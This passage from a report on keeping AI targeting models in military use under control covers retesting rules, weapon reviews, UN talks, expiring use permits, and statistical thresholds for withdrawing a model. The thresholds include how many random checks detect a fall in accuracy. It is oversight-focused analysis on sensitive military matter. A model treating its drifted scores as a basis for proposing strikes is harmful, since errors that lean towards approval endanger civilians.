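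The programme's other aim is trust. Kitware, which developed ALIGN, claims in *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* that the first phase increased people's trust and willingness to delegate triage decisions. *Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems* (2025) reports a similar link. In a survey of 150 Americans by Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a majority preferred an AI that reasons like a thoughtful person for military targeting, assuming equal accuracy. But this trust is not evidence that a model's limit is right, because of the trust trap that Tomašev and colleagues describe.

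According to Kitware, a second phase began in April 2025. It covers cybersecurity, conflicting values and delegation with no person supervising each decision. In September 2025, DARPA still had not settled on a list of attributes. No results from the cybersecurity work seem to be public, nor do any tests of this kind of steering on targeting.

### Retesting and legal review

A retrained or newly instructed model is untested. The main American rule on this, Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems, requires the military to test and evaluate a system again if its operating state changes, for example through machine learning, to make sure that it keeps its safety features and still works as intended. The current version dates from January 2023, and no later revision seems to be public. Tan (2026) was still calling for an update in July of that year, in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons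 Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, because people can't agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon.

The directive covers weapons that select and attack targets by themselves and weapons that attack targets a person has selected. It probably does not cover software that only proposes targets to a staff, so engineers could retrain such a model without having to run the tests the directive requires.

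That boundary may not last long. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, describes a revision of American targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 without announcing it. The new text foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but doesn't supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Only the 2018 edition is public, so outsiders can't check whether the new one covers retesting.

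Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol requires states to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States and Israel haven't joined the protocol, though the United States reviews weapons under its own policy. The Red Cross's 2006 guide to these reviews says that states should also review a weapon they have modified, or one that a new treaty may affect. A retrained model inside an autonomous weapon would seem to qualify, but lawyers disagree about whether a program that advises military staff is a means or method of warfare. A lower casualty cut-off value wouldn't by itself require a review, because it isn't a treaty. On a narrow reading, lowering the score at which the system proposes a person as a target wouldn't either, since the software stays the same. An army should therefore require its own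 tests after any change to the weights, the threshold, the standing instructions or the area of use.

International talks haven't filled these gaps. The Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, gave government experts two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons and to recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The conference didn't authorise negotiations on a binding treaty. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, and that the convention works by consensus.

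Press accounts of the outcome of the talks mention no decision on systems that learn or change after an army fields them. The Red Cross wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons, and Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) notes that AI may make a weapon's behaviour harder to predict. A future rule on predictability could therefore cover weapons that change with each retraining. It would probably not cover a model that proposes targets to people, because the talks concern weapons that attack without anyone approving the strike.

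### Limiting use to a place, a period and a type of target

An army can limit its own use of a model without a treaty, by issuing a written permit that covers only the conditions someone has tested. A permit might allow a detector to propose military lorries, seen by one type of camera, on open farmland in two named districts, from 1 April to 30 June, under the civilian-harm order of 12 March. Outside those conditions, the software shows no suggestions.

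The expiry date matters because, without one, a model can stay in use when everyone is too busy to review it. Staff preparing the first strikes on Iran reportedly ignored alerts about outdated records, and the planning went on. If a permit runs out and nobody renews it, the model stops. The permit should also end early if the army issues a new harm order, changes the camera, moves the civilians out or learns that the enemy has found out how the model works.

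A permit has to last long enough to produce evidence for its renewal. As in the earlier example, a staff that makes 300 decisions a day and checks one in 20 needs about 17 days to detect a fall from 90% to 85%. A one-week permit would come up for renewal after only 105 checks, too few to detect that fall. But if the enemy repaints its lorries every six weeks, a six-month permit would be too long, because it would span about four paint schemes. A permit of around 30 days would suit this example, and a slower war could justify a longer one.

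An expiring permit limits how long an error in the model can continue, whichever kind of change caused it, but doesn't correct the model. Its weakness is that it may run out in the middle of an offensive, when the commander is tempted to sign the renewal without reading it. Requiring recent check results on the same page would make them harder to overlook.

### Withdrawing the model

Some problems call for taking the model out of use while engineers look for a remedy, or for good:

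- Independent checks find errors that nearly all go towards approving strikes.
- Nobody can establish which rule the labels followed.
- The army has no staff to run independent checks, so nobody knows how accurate the model is.
- The enemy changes his habits faster than engineers can retrain.
- Each retraining raises the scores of people whom investigators have confirmed as civilians.
- The army has narrowed its definition of a target, and the old labels don't separate the people it now protects.

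The army should set a numerical threshold for the first sign before it is under wartime pressure. Suppose it accepts a model that wrongly approves 2% of proposals, and decides to stop using a model if 50 random checks find four or more wrong approvals. A model at the accepted rate would fail this test by chance about 2% of the time. If the limit on civilian deaths fell from five to two and the outdated model then wrongly approved 15% of proposals, it would fail about 95% of the time.

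A commander can order his own staff to stop using a model, and his superiors, up to the defence secretary, can order it more widely. The developer can only hold back the next version. Analysts and lawyers are usually the first to see evidence that a model is outdated, but they can only advise. It would make sense to let them pause the model for a day or two while someone investigates their objection, and to let only the commander restart it.

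Withdrawal can be partial. An army might stop using a model to score people but keep its ship detector, or hide the model's output from staff but keep comparing it with their decisions. If the army stops using the model altogether, staff who have relied on it may be slow or out of practice. An army that never rehearses working without its model will be reluctant to withdraw it.

After the army switches the model off, the names it put on a target list stay there, and approvals that followed its suggestions stay in the archive, where they can become training labels for its replacement. Someone has to mark and review both, starting with the people and buildings the army hasn't yet attacked.

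The remedies differ in which kind of change they repair:

| Remedy | Change of battlefield | Enemy adaptation | Change of standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on new cases | Repairs it once there are enough labelled cases | Repairs it until the enemy changes again, and may raise civilians' scores | Repairs it slowly, unless someone relabels the old files |
| Limit set outside the model | No repair | No repair | Repairs a new number at once, but not a new meaning of "civilian" or treatment of doubt |
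| Steering by stated values | No repair | No repair | Might repair new numbers and new meanings, but untested in targeting |
| Permit with an expiry date | Limits how long errors last | Limits how long errors last | Limits how long errors last |
| Withdrawal | Ends the model's new errors | Ends the model's new errors | Ends the model's new errors, if the staff know the new rule |
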